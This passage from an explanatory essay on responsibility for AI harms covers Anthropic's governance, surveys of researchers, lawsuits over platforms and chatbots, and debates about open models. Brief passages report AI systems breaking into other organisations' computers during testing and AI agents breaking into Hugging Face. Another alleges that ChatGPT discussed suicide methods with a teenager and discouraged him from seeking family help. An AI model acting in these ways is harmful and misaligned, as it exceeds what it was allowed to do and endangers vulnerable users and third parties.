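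The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. Its trustees must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they choose their own successors. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives for decisions whose consequences reach far beyond the company.

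The seven founders control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. Buyers of ordinary shares split the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no ordinary votes (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". If the founders can't agree, their special share follows the split in the public vote. The special share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

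Unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, an investor who wants Anthropic to release a model early can complain or sell but can't replace the board. This gives the people in charge more freedom to act on their values, and makes the public more dependent on what those values are. Zuckerberg has had similar freedom at Facebook for years.

The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, so it can stop a particular release only through the directors it has chosen. Before the flotation, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. Fried thought this was a strength, because trustees who can lose their jobs will avoid a disaster like the one at Ben & Jerry's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees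 support them. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Nobody yet knows how the trustees would act in a crisis.

The founders have a financial interest too. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million ordinary shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion, and someone who plans to give money to good causes may still want more to give.

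The share structure doesn't reduce what Anthropic owes. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September. According to Mowshowitz, its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic can easily cover the difference for now, because it kept about $117 billion from the sale of shares. But it signed those contracts expecting very fast growth, and it has to pay suppliers even if they have no vote. A long pause would therefore be expensive even if every shareholder approved of it.

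Changing who holds the votes at Anthropic also cannot hold back OpenAI or Google. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and that it will not slow down alone. In the invented game, a lab that holds back only when its rivals do has a *w* between one third and 2. A lab that cared nothing for outsiders could also publicly promise to hold back if its rivals did, and they could find out whether it would keep that promise only by holding back first.

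## What AI researchers say about their own responsibility

Most of the people quoted so far run AI companies or have fallen out with one. Surveys and interviews cover a larger, less outspoken group of researchers, and some include questions about responsibility. The results give some support to Amodei's view of scientists, but the most encouraging figure comes from one question that respondents could have interpreted in several ways.

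### The University College London survey

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) carried out what it thinks is the largest survey of AI researchers, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted on an online archive since 2020 and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. It sent two reminders and offered no payment. Within about a month, 7,595 people had started the survey and 5,318 had finished it. The team analysed the answers of 4,260 people who had finished and ticked a consent box.

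Of these, 77% worked at universities or research organisations and the rest in industry or government. Most had doctorates (71%) and most were men (81%). They worked in 92 countries, with the largest groups in the United States (25%), the United Kingdom (11%) and China (8%), though the survey was offered only in English.

Two thirds of respondents agreed that "the people who create AI systems" should be responsible for the effects their work has on the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because people who develop a technology have often found it easy to pass responsibility for its effects to users.

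The team also asked an open-ended question about what one thing most worried respondents about AI. They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three for each answer. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues think the answers about misuse fit a familiar pattern, in which people regard a technology and its creators as neutral and think the problem is how others use it. That is close to the neutral-tool view, and at first sight it seems to conflict with the view of the two thirds who would hold creators responsible.

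### How both results can be true

The two answers may have come from different people, since a quarter of the respondents could fit entirely within the third who didn't agree that creators should be responsible. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of groups such as men and women, people with different employers, and optimists and pessimists, but they didn't compare respondents by whether they agreed about creators' responsibility. The paper therefore doesn't show whether people who worry about misuse are more willing to excuse the creators.

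But one person could consistently give both answers, because the open question asked about the harm that worried people most, while the other asked who should be responsible for harm in general. Someone may think criminals are the most likely source of harm from voice cloning and still think the greeting-card company should have checked for consent.

The "users" in these answers also include some very large organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues define malicious use as harm done on purpose by members of the public or criminals, but the answer they print as an example blames "bad actors, armed forces and profit-hungry corporations". Some corporations that use AI also develop it, so a respondent who worries about misuse may have a frontier lab in mind. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described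 a particular misuse, which left it unclear who they thought would do what.

Other respondents worried about the technology or its makers, citing hype, poor performance, opaque models, the sources of training data, the profit motive and the concentration of power in a few companies. Each of these worries was fairly rare, but their shares add up to about 21%, compared with about 27% for the four kinds of misuse. Both totals count some answers twice, which is why the second is higher than the "nearly a quarter" above. Misuse therefore dominates the answers less than it appears from the headline figure, although some complaints about hype and performance have little to do with anybody's conduct.

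Many of the two-thirds who agreed that the creators of AI systems should be responsible may have meant somebody other than themselves, since 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. A university theorist, for example, may have been thinking of OpenAI. The question also doesn't distinguish blame from a duty to prevent harm or an obligation to pay for it. It mentions only creators, so respondents might have agreed just as readily that users or regulators should be responsible.

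O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for their research and society answers for what people do with it, but also evidence that researchers don't regard AI as morally neutral. The summary of the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), fits the idea of a division, since it says researchers want the public involved downstream and not upstream. This presumably means in decisions about using AI more than in decisions about what to research.

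### Basic researchers in Germany

A much smaller study shows how such a division can look from inside a laboratory. Two sociologists and a philosopher at a German cluster for basic AI research held seven group discussions by video with 21 colleagues from eight projects, mostly on computer vision and robotics. Doctoral students were in the same groups as professors, which may have made them more careful about what they said. The interviewers warn that the findings apply only to that institution.

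Most participants found it hard to say what effect their work might have on society. One professor said the best possible outcome would be a closer match between laboratory experiments and a model's predictions, then remarked that this wasn't really about society. A doctoral student pointed out that the group wasn't building a self-driving Tesla and thought the work might produce results in ten to fifty years. Another professor, whose group studied how people interact with robots, felt no personal role in making the results beneficial and expected the people who eventually built such robots to think about it more.

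Participants tended to say that it was too early to judge the consequences during a project, and that after publication the outcome was up to other people. One doctoral student called harmful uses the natural outcome of publishing openly. If participants are right on both points, researchers are never responsible, because they never have knowledge and control at the same time. Dent would point to the time just before publication, when researchers have some of both.

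Some also thought misuse was inevitable. One professor argued that if ninety-nine out of a hundred scientists refuse to do something harmful, the remaining one can still do it. Joliot had doubted Szilard's pact for much the same reason.

But one participant, a professor who worked on recognising faces and emotions, said it was a poor excuse that each contribution is small, because small contributions add up to street cameras that can identify passers-by and interpret their feelings. A colleague replied that leaving this research to private companies would be worse, since university researchers could at least warn legislators. The participants readily accepted some duties, such as working hard, treating experimental subjects properly and sharing results. These duties concern how to do research, and a scientist could fulfil them all without ever asking who will use the results.

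Several of these researchers could probably have agreed with the UCL statement in good conscience, because they didn't think of themselves as creating AI systems.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found that people who work closer to products struggle with the question too. They interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge of public interest in AI, and analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They list four things that people find mentally demanding about AI: attributing responsibility for its effects on society, keeping up with the news, talking to people outside one's own group, and weighing one goal against another.

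In their account, people cope by relying on frames, or ready-made ways of interpreting something new. Some see an AI system as an ordinary software tool, and others as something more like a coworker or companion. The frame presumably affects whom they blame. When a tool causes harm, people look for the person who used it, but when a coworker makes a mistake, they also ask who hired and supervised that person. Survey answers may therefore depend partly on which comparison the wording brings to mind.

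### University and company researchers

If employers' interests shape opinions, company researchers should be more willing than university researchers to excuse the makers of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues do not compare the two groups on the question about creators' responsibility, but they do on some other questions. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) give another comparison in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, based on a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts.

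| | Universities | Companies | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should train models only on text and images whose creators have given explicit permission | 47% | 43% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Mentioned hype as a main worry | 4% | 7% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Mentioned jobs as a main worry | 7% | 9% | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Have little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | McClain and colleagues |

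The most surprising result is that company researchers were about as likely as academics to want explicit permission for training data, even though AI companies save a great deal of money if they can train on whatever they find online. The small gap between the groups was not statistically significant. Company researchers more often said that the public worries too much about AI's risks. According to Karanam, about the same share of each group chose existential risk.

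The Pew result shows a much wider gap. People inside companies may trust them more because they know them better, or because they would rather not think badly of their employers. People who distrust companies may also stay at universities. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the gap doesn't come from a general tendency to trust institutions. Nearly four in ten of the company experts lacked confidence in firms like their employers.

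*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier survey, run in September and October 2019, of people who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored fairly well for companies, while Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. The American public also trusted Facebook least.

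So researchers already distinguished between AI labs and Facebook more than six years before Amodei's remarks at Davos. But they put Google among the more trusted companies, so they weren't marking down every firm with a platform. Facebook's poor score may partly reflect the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook users' data, which came a year and a half before the survey. The score also doesn't show what Facebook's own staff thought they owed the public.

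### Who should make AI safe

The UCL team took some of its questions from surveys of the British public so that it could compare the answers. Its summary reports that researchers and the public differed on who is responsible for making sure people use AI safely, but gives no figures. One of those surveys suggests that the public wants AI regulated by law. When the Alan Turing Institute (2023) asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI, 62% chose laws and regulations, and 59% chose clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI's decision.

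After reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government and 7% the company that the AI had broken into. Among the oldest respondents, 21% chose the researchers or engineers. The UCL question about "the people who create AI systems" did not separate companies from their staff, so a researcher who agreed with it may have meant that a company should be responsible, rather than accepting responsibility personally.

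For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study in late 2025, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 risks, from fraud to AI-designed weapons. For each risk, they rated how responsible seven groups of people and organisations were for addressing it, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

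For nearly every risk, the typical rating for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies were rated about the same. The people AI affects were mostly rated 2 or 3, and users were rated moderate at most. One expert took almost the reverse of Bosworth's position. The expert accepted that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation on social media, but wrote that "the platforms should bear the brunt of our concern" and wanted to treat AI developers the same way.

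Saeri and colleagues argue that a safeguard in a general model can reduce many risks at once, whereas a deployer or user may act too late or on too small a scale to stop the worst ones. They also found that the groups most responsible were not the most vulnerable. Users and the general public bear much of the harm, so developers have less reason to prevent it than they would if it fell on them.

The study is good evidence that informed people reject the neutral-tool view as a general rule for today's largest models. It is weaker evidence on whether developers are to blame. Saeri and colleagues told the experts to combine in one rating an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its part in causing it, so a lab could score highly mainly because it has the skills and money to help. Reading other people's reasons can correct misunderstandings, but it can also draw a panel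 towards agreement. The experts also rated categories of organisation, so a researcher's 5 for "general-purpose developers" doesn't show what she would do if her own lab wanted to release a model too early.

### Who replies to a survey

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, and the researchers analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. This is normal for an unpaid email survey of busy people, and they mention a similar survey of AI scientists that reached 8%. Zhang and colleagues reached 17% in 2019, perhaps because they offered one participant in ten a $250 gift card.

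A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. That may have happened here, because researchers who care about society's problems are probably more willing to spend time on a survey about them. With 4,260 replies, the margin of error on the two-thirds figure is about one and a half percentage points either way, but a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. If researchers who think creators should be responsible were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, then in an evenly split field two people who agreed would reply for every one who didn't, which is the result UCL got. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be 40%.

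Nobody knows the real ratio, and it could be reversed if worried people were too disillusioned to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection and warn against reading too much into the results. Only a strong bias could turn a small minority into two thirds, so it is fairly safe to say that many AI researchers hold this view, but less certain that most do.

The answers are also more than two years old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. At the time, 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Some may have changed their minds since AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

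### From opinions to conduct

Agreeing with a statement in an anonymous survey has no consequences for the respondent. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing conduct by asking researchers what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Some 58% strongly opposed other researchers doing such work, but only 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. These answers are still predictions, and a person who is sure they would resign over a hypothetical project may feel differently when it means confronting their manager and losing the salary that pays their mortgage.

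Their results on publication show a similar gap between what researchers support and the effort they will make for it. A majority (59%) supported review before publication for work with some chance of doing harm, a fairly demanding position, since it would let someone else delay a researcher's paper. The impact statements that NeurIPS required a year later were much easier, and many authors spent less than an hour on them. The 2020 authors were not necessarily the people surveyed in 2019, and some may have thought the exercise badly designed. Still, if most researchers sincerely wanted such scrutiny, they might have put more effort into the statements.

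In a smaller example from UCL's summary, the researchers wanted AI to reflect human values but paid little attention to social science, which studies what people value and how technologies affect them.

What people do in public is better evidence than survey answers, though of a different kind. The lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI development did so under their own names, where their employers could see it. But they chose to come forward, so they cannot be taken to represent the colleagues who didn't. Surveys reach ordinary researchers but record only what they say.

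None of these studies asked the founders or staff of platform companies the same questions, so none directly tests Amodei's comparison. The UCL sample may include researchers employed by Meta or Google, but it consists of people who write AI papers and would miss most of those who design a news feed or sell advertising. If two thirds of Facebook's product managers also agreed that the creators of a system should be responsible for its effects, the UCL figure would not show a difference between them and scientists. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, thought her colleagues meant well.

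A fair test would ask both groups about their own products and compare what they did when they learned of a harm. It would also treat leaders separately, because Amodei was talking about the few people who run these companies, while the typical respondent to the UCL survey was a university researcher with no say over what any company releases.

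## How courts have treated the platform defence

Platform companies, which the surveys left out, now face thousands of plaintiffs over the effects of their services. In the past, US courts usually dismissed such cases early under a federal statute, so platforms seldom had to answer them. But in 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta. A German court also denied Google the protection that search engines normally have, after Google's AI wrote false statements about a publisher.

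### What Section 230 protects

The statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 after two New York cases had made it legally safer for online companies to ignore what people posted. In 1991 a federal judge ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried, because it had no more chance to check the contents than a bookshop has to read its stock. Four years later a state judge ruled that a competitor, Prodigy, was liable as a publisher for a user's post accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, largely because Prodigy removed offensive messages to keep its forums fit for families. Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to reverse the Prodigy decision and let the young internet grow with little regulation.

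The section's main rule, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, is that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A second rule protects services that remove material in good faith. Small forums and people who forward a message get the same protection as Facebook. The author of a post remains liable, and the protection has exceptions for federal crimes, copyright and, since 2018, some sex-trafficking claims.

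Courts soon read the main rule broadly. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected a hoax victim's case against AOL, although he had told the company that the posts about him were false. Under that reading, a platform that knowingly leaves up a defamatory post is as protected as one that has never seen it. Ordinary ideas of blame, by contrast, depend heavily on what a person knew.

Platforms have also changed since Section 230 became law in 1996. Schneier, a security researcher, thinks that choosing posts by algorithm made them more like publishers. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about YouTube's recommendations that could have settled whether Section 230 covers them, but it decided the case on other grounds.

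### Suing over the design

Lawyers found a way round Section 230 by basing their claims on a platform's design rather than its users' posts. The statute applies only when a claim treats a platform as the publisher of somebody else's words. Facebook's engineers, for example, chose to make the feed endless. If a design is dangerous whatever people post, the company may owe its users the same care as a carmaker does.

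This argument had an early success against Snapchat, an app with a filter that showed the user's speed. Some young people believed they would get a reward for passing 100 miles an hour. Two families sued after their sons died in a high-speed crash, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the case go ahead. Snapchat's owner could have removed the filter without checking or deleting any messages, so the claim didn't treat it as a publisher.

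The social media cases apply the same reasoning to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications that arrive during lessons, and age checks that a ten-year-old can pass by lying. Defenders of the platforms reply that an endless feed of dull posts would hold nobody's attention, so the harm comes from the content. This argument has some force, particularly when the complaint is about an algorithm that selects posts on dieting. But it is a poor defence of a weak age check, or of a notification that, regardless of its content, wakes a child at two in the morning.

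### The trials of 2026

In the first of these cases to reach a verdict, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube repeatedly questioned whether the evidence strayed into content that Section 230 protects, and YouTube argued that it wasn't a social media platform at all. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. In March, after five weeks in a Los Angeles court, the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

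A substantial factor needn't be the only cause, and a verdict about one woman doesn't show that social media harms teenagers in general. The $6 million award is also trivial for these companies. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, or about $6 million every 15 minutes. The number of other plaintiffs should worry it more. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, counts 2,400 addiction suits in the federal litigation alone, and the same award in each would cost about $14 billion.

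The Los Angeles judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. The companies will argue their case in later filings, and California appeals often take more than a year, so a decision is unlikely before 2027. The outcome may well depend on whether the jury could judge the platforms' design separately from the posts.

New Mexico's attorney general relied on a different argument, that Meta had misled the public. In March a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, MediaPost reported in *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Section 230 offers little protection against such a claim, because the statements about the product are the company's own. In August a judge added $567 million for treatment and prevention after ruling that Meta had contributed to the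 state's youth mental health crisis, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026). He treated the harm as a public nuisance, an old doctrine under which courts can make a factory owner pay to clean up a river. The attorney general called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limited his power to protect children online, Raw Story reported in *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

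Meta tried to stop the federal cases by appealing before any trial. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit ruled that the appeal came too early, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from a lawsuit, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains. The judges didn't decide how far the defence extends. The ruling still weakens the defence in practice, because a company that can't get a case dismissed early has to hand over internal documents and send its executives to testify, even if it wins in the end.

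Eight days later, four states went to trial against Meta in Oakland, with $1.4 trillion at stake, according to Stanciuc. The states accused Meta of designing features to addict children, hiding the dangers, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. The head of Instagram had started testifying, and Mark Zuckerberg was due to follow, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month's revenue, to settle with 47 states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reports that Meta also promised daily time limits for children, no push notifications during school hours, stronger age checks and limits on "like" counts. Most of these are design changes, though Meta also promised controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. Because of the settlement,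 the jury never decided whether the states were right.

A separate New Mexico case, which did not concern addiction, led to an even larger sum. A jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. In October a judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion, as AP reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Penalties for false statements give companies a reason to be honest, but also to say as little as possible about safety.

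The Los Angeles and New Mexico decisions all come from trial courts, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow them.

### When the system writes its own words

Section 230 covers information supplied by another provider, and the statute defines a provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing that information. A chatbot's replies are generated by the company's own model, so the company appears to be at least partly responsible for creating them. In 2023 Cox and Wyden both said that their law doesn't protect such output, and Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during the Supreme Court's hearing on YouTube. But courts don't have to follow what a law's sponsors say decades later or what one judge says at a hearing.

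A company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people have written. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google made roughly this argument about AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, saying they are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. The argument has some force when a summary repeats one source almost word for word, but very little when the summary makes a claim found in none of its sources.

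In January 2026 somebody searched for the name of a German publisher, Verlagshaus24, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It connected the publisher with other companies it had no link to, and the first source it listed, an article by a law firm, didn't mention the publisher. The publisher's lawyer complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer filled in the form, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary.

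On 28 May, Munich's regional court ordered Google to stop making most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). German courts had previously treated search engines as only indirectly involved in the harm a web page does, so a search engine had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation. The Munich judges held Google directly responsible because the overview was Google's own content. The overview answered the question in new words, under its own headings, and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges also held that Google had to accept responsibility for the results because it had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms.

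Search engines have lighter duties for two reasons, and the judges found that neither applied to Google's summaries. People need search engines to find things on the internet, but they can manage with links alone. A search engine also can't easily investigate what other people have written, but Google can check its own summary against the pages behind it.

The judges were also concerned that a victim might have nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages hadn't made the false claims, so the publisher had no case against them. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a claim that took some work to disprove. This is a version of the problem of many hands, and the court solved it by assigning liability to the company that had control.

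Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The Munich court replied that a newspaper can be liable for a false headline even though readers could open the paper and check. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if people had to verify each one. In 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia was more receptive to a similar defence. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost, partly because the company warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The two decisions are largely compatible because the facts differed. The Munich judges found no such warning in the overview, and anyone who typed the same search might have seen it.

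The Munich ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is a preliminary order, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation, and it awards the publisher no damages. German law doesn't require fault for this kind of order, so the court didn't have to find that Google had been careless. The court also left open whether Google must check a summary only after somebody complains, because this publisher had complained. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

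*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes rulings by other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, that reach similar conclusions under different laws. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. The Frankfurt court accepted the principle but dismissed the case because the summary turned out not to be false, as PPC Land notes in *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

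If these rulings stand, the cost to Google could be large. Schneier calculates that an error rate of 10% would mean 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That assumes every search produces a summary, so the figure is too high, and most errors harm nobody. But even a hundredth of that number would be far more than any staff could check by hand.

### The families' cases against Character.AI and OpenAI

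The best-known American cases about chatbots concern the deaths of teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She argued that the app was a defective product that drew children into emotional dependence and lacked basic safeguards.

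Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case on the grounds that its characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. It didn't rely on Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She wasn't prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and she allowed product-defect claims as long as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. So Garcia's lawyers had to separate design from content much as Kaley's did, even though Character.AI's own model had written the content.

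In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they didn't disclose. No jury decided whether the app's design had contributed to Sewell's death.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October. In a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company also had serious trouble earning revenue, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the bankruptcy filing, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the company or its users' data must address child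 safety and privacy.

Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits against a company and leaves the people suing to share its remaining assets with other creditors. A family with a strong case against a small AI company may therefore collect very little, which gives the family's lawyers a reason to look for a richer company further up the supply chain.

OpenAI is much richer, and families have sued it too. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI had cut short its safety tests to release the model before a Google launch. Seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, for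 instance by getting round its safeguards.

That answer is close to the neutral-tool view, since it blames the harm on misuse. But OpenAI ran the service, and the Raines said its systems had flagged hundreds of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had a warning about this user, which the inventor of a general method would not have. It is harder to say whether a safer design would have saved him, since OpenAI said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.

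### When one company builds the model and another uses it

In most of these cases, the company that built the system also ran it. The greeting-card company in the invented voice fraud did not build its speech model, and courts have said much less about how to divide responsibility between such a company and its supplier.

Courts have been fairly clear that a deployer can't blame the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard from a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had promised a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal held that the airline was as responsible for the chatbot as for the rest of its website. Schneier thinks the law should treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This would give the customer an obvious company to sue, but wouldn't settle whether that company could recover the money from the developer of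 a faulty model.

The Munich court's reasoning is difficult to apply when one company decides to offer AI summaries and another controls the algorithms. Google did both for its overviews, so the judges did not need to consider which matters more. If a newspaper uses OpenAI's model to summarise its articles, the newspaper decides to offer the summaries and OpenAI controls the algorithms. In the United States, the newspaper might try to use Section 230 by arguing that another provider, OpenAI, supplied the words. That would be harder if the newspaper had written detailed instructions for the model, because it would then have helped to develop the summaries.

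Judge Conway's ruling on Google goes furthest towards defining a developer's legal position. Two former Google engineers had founded Character.AI, and Garcia alleged that the app was built with Google's models and technical help. The judge let her pursue a claim against Google as the maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if the component is defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

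Under that test, a lab that only sold access to a non-defective speech model would probably not be liable for the greeting-card fraud, but a lab whose engineers had helped design the app without a consent check might be. It is much less clear when a general model is itself defective. A model that will copy any voice for any customer could count as defective, or it could count as a powerful component that the buyer is supposed to add safeguards to. Garcia's case might have answered this, but Google settled it.

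## The arguments for and against open research and open models

Courts have only begun to say what AI companies owe the people their products affect, but scientists have long expected one another to publish what they find. The American sociologist Robert Merton described this expectation in a 1942 essay on the norms of science. He wrote that scientists also expect one another to judge a claim without regard to who makes it, to put knowledge ahead of personal gain, and to test a claim before accepting it. He called the norm of sharing findings "communism". Under it, a discoverer earns recognition but doesn't own the discovery and can't decide who may use it. "Secrecy is the antithesis of this norm," Merton wrote, and he thought the norm incompatible with treating technology as private property.

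Publication lets other people repeat an experiment and catch its mistakes. It also establishes who gets credit, which in Merton's account is the only reward scientists receive for giving a discovery away. And it lets later researchers build on earlier work. In 2017, for example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When Gregory Breit's committee held back papers in 1940, it preserved the researchers' credit, but hardly anyone could check or use their work.

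Scientists don't always follow the norm of openness. In 1974 Ian Mitroff reported that leading researchers on the Apollo moon rocks sometimes defended secrecy as useful to science. But some AI researchers still take the norm seriously, including those in the German discussion groups.

### Three kinds of openness

An AI developer can publish its methods, release a model's weights, or disclose how it made and tested the model. People call all three "openness", but each gives outsiders something different.

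| What the developer shares | What outsiders can do | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Repeat the work, if they can afford the computing | The finished model |
| Weights | Run, study and alter the model | The training data and an account of the training |
| An account of how it made and tested the model | Judge how careful the developer was | The means to run the model or repeat the tests |

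A developer can be open about some parts of its work and not others. Makers of open-weight models need not publish their training data, full code or training process, as China's state news agency, Xinhua, points out in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). When the Chinese company Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it promised to release the weights but didn't disclose the new training data, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A lab can also keep its weights private while publishing hundreds of pages on its safety tests.

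Papers, model weights and safety test reports also carry different dangers. A criminal who reads a paper on training language models still needs a great deal of money and skill to train one, whereas a criminal who downloads the weights has the finished model. A report on safety tests seldom helps anyone do harm unless it explains how the testers got past the safeguards. Merton's norm applies most directly to methods, so anyone who argues that scientists, let alone companies, should give away the finished model needs a further argument.

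### The case for open models

Many technology companies made that argument in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. The White House was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models at the time. Microsoft says more than 270 organisations eventually signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline.

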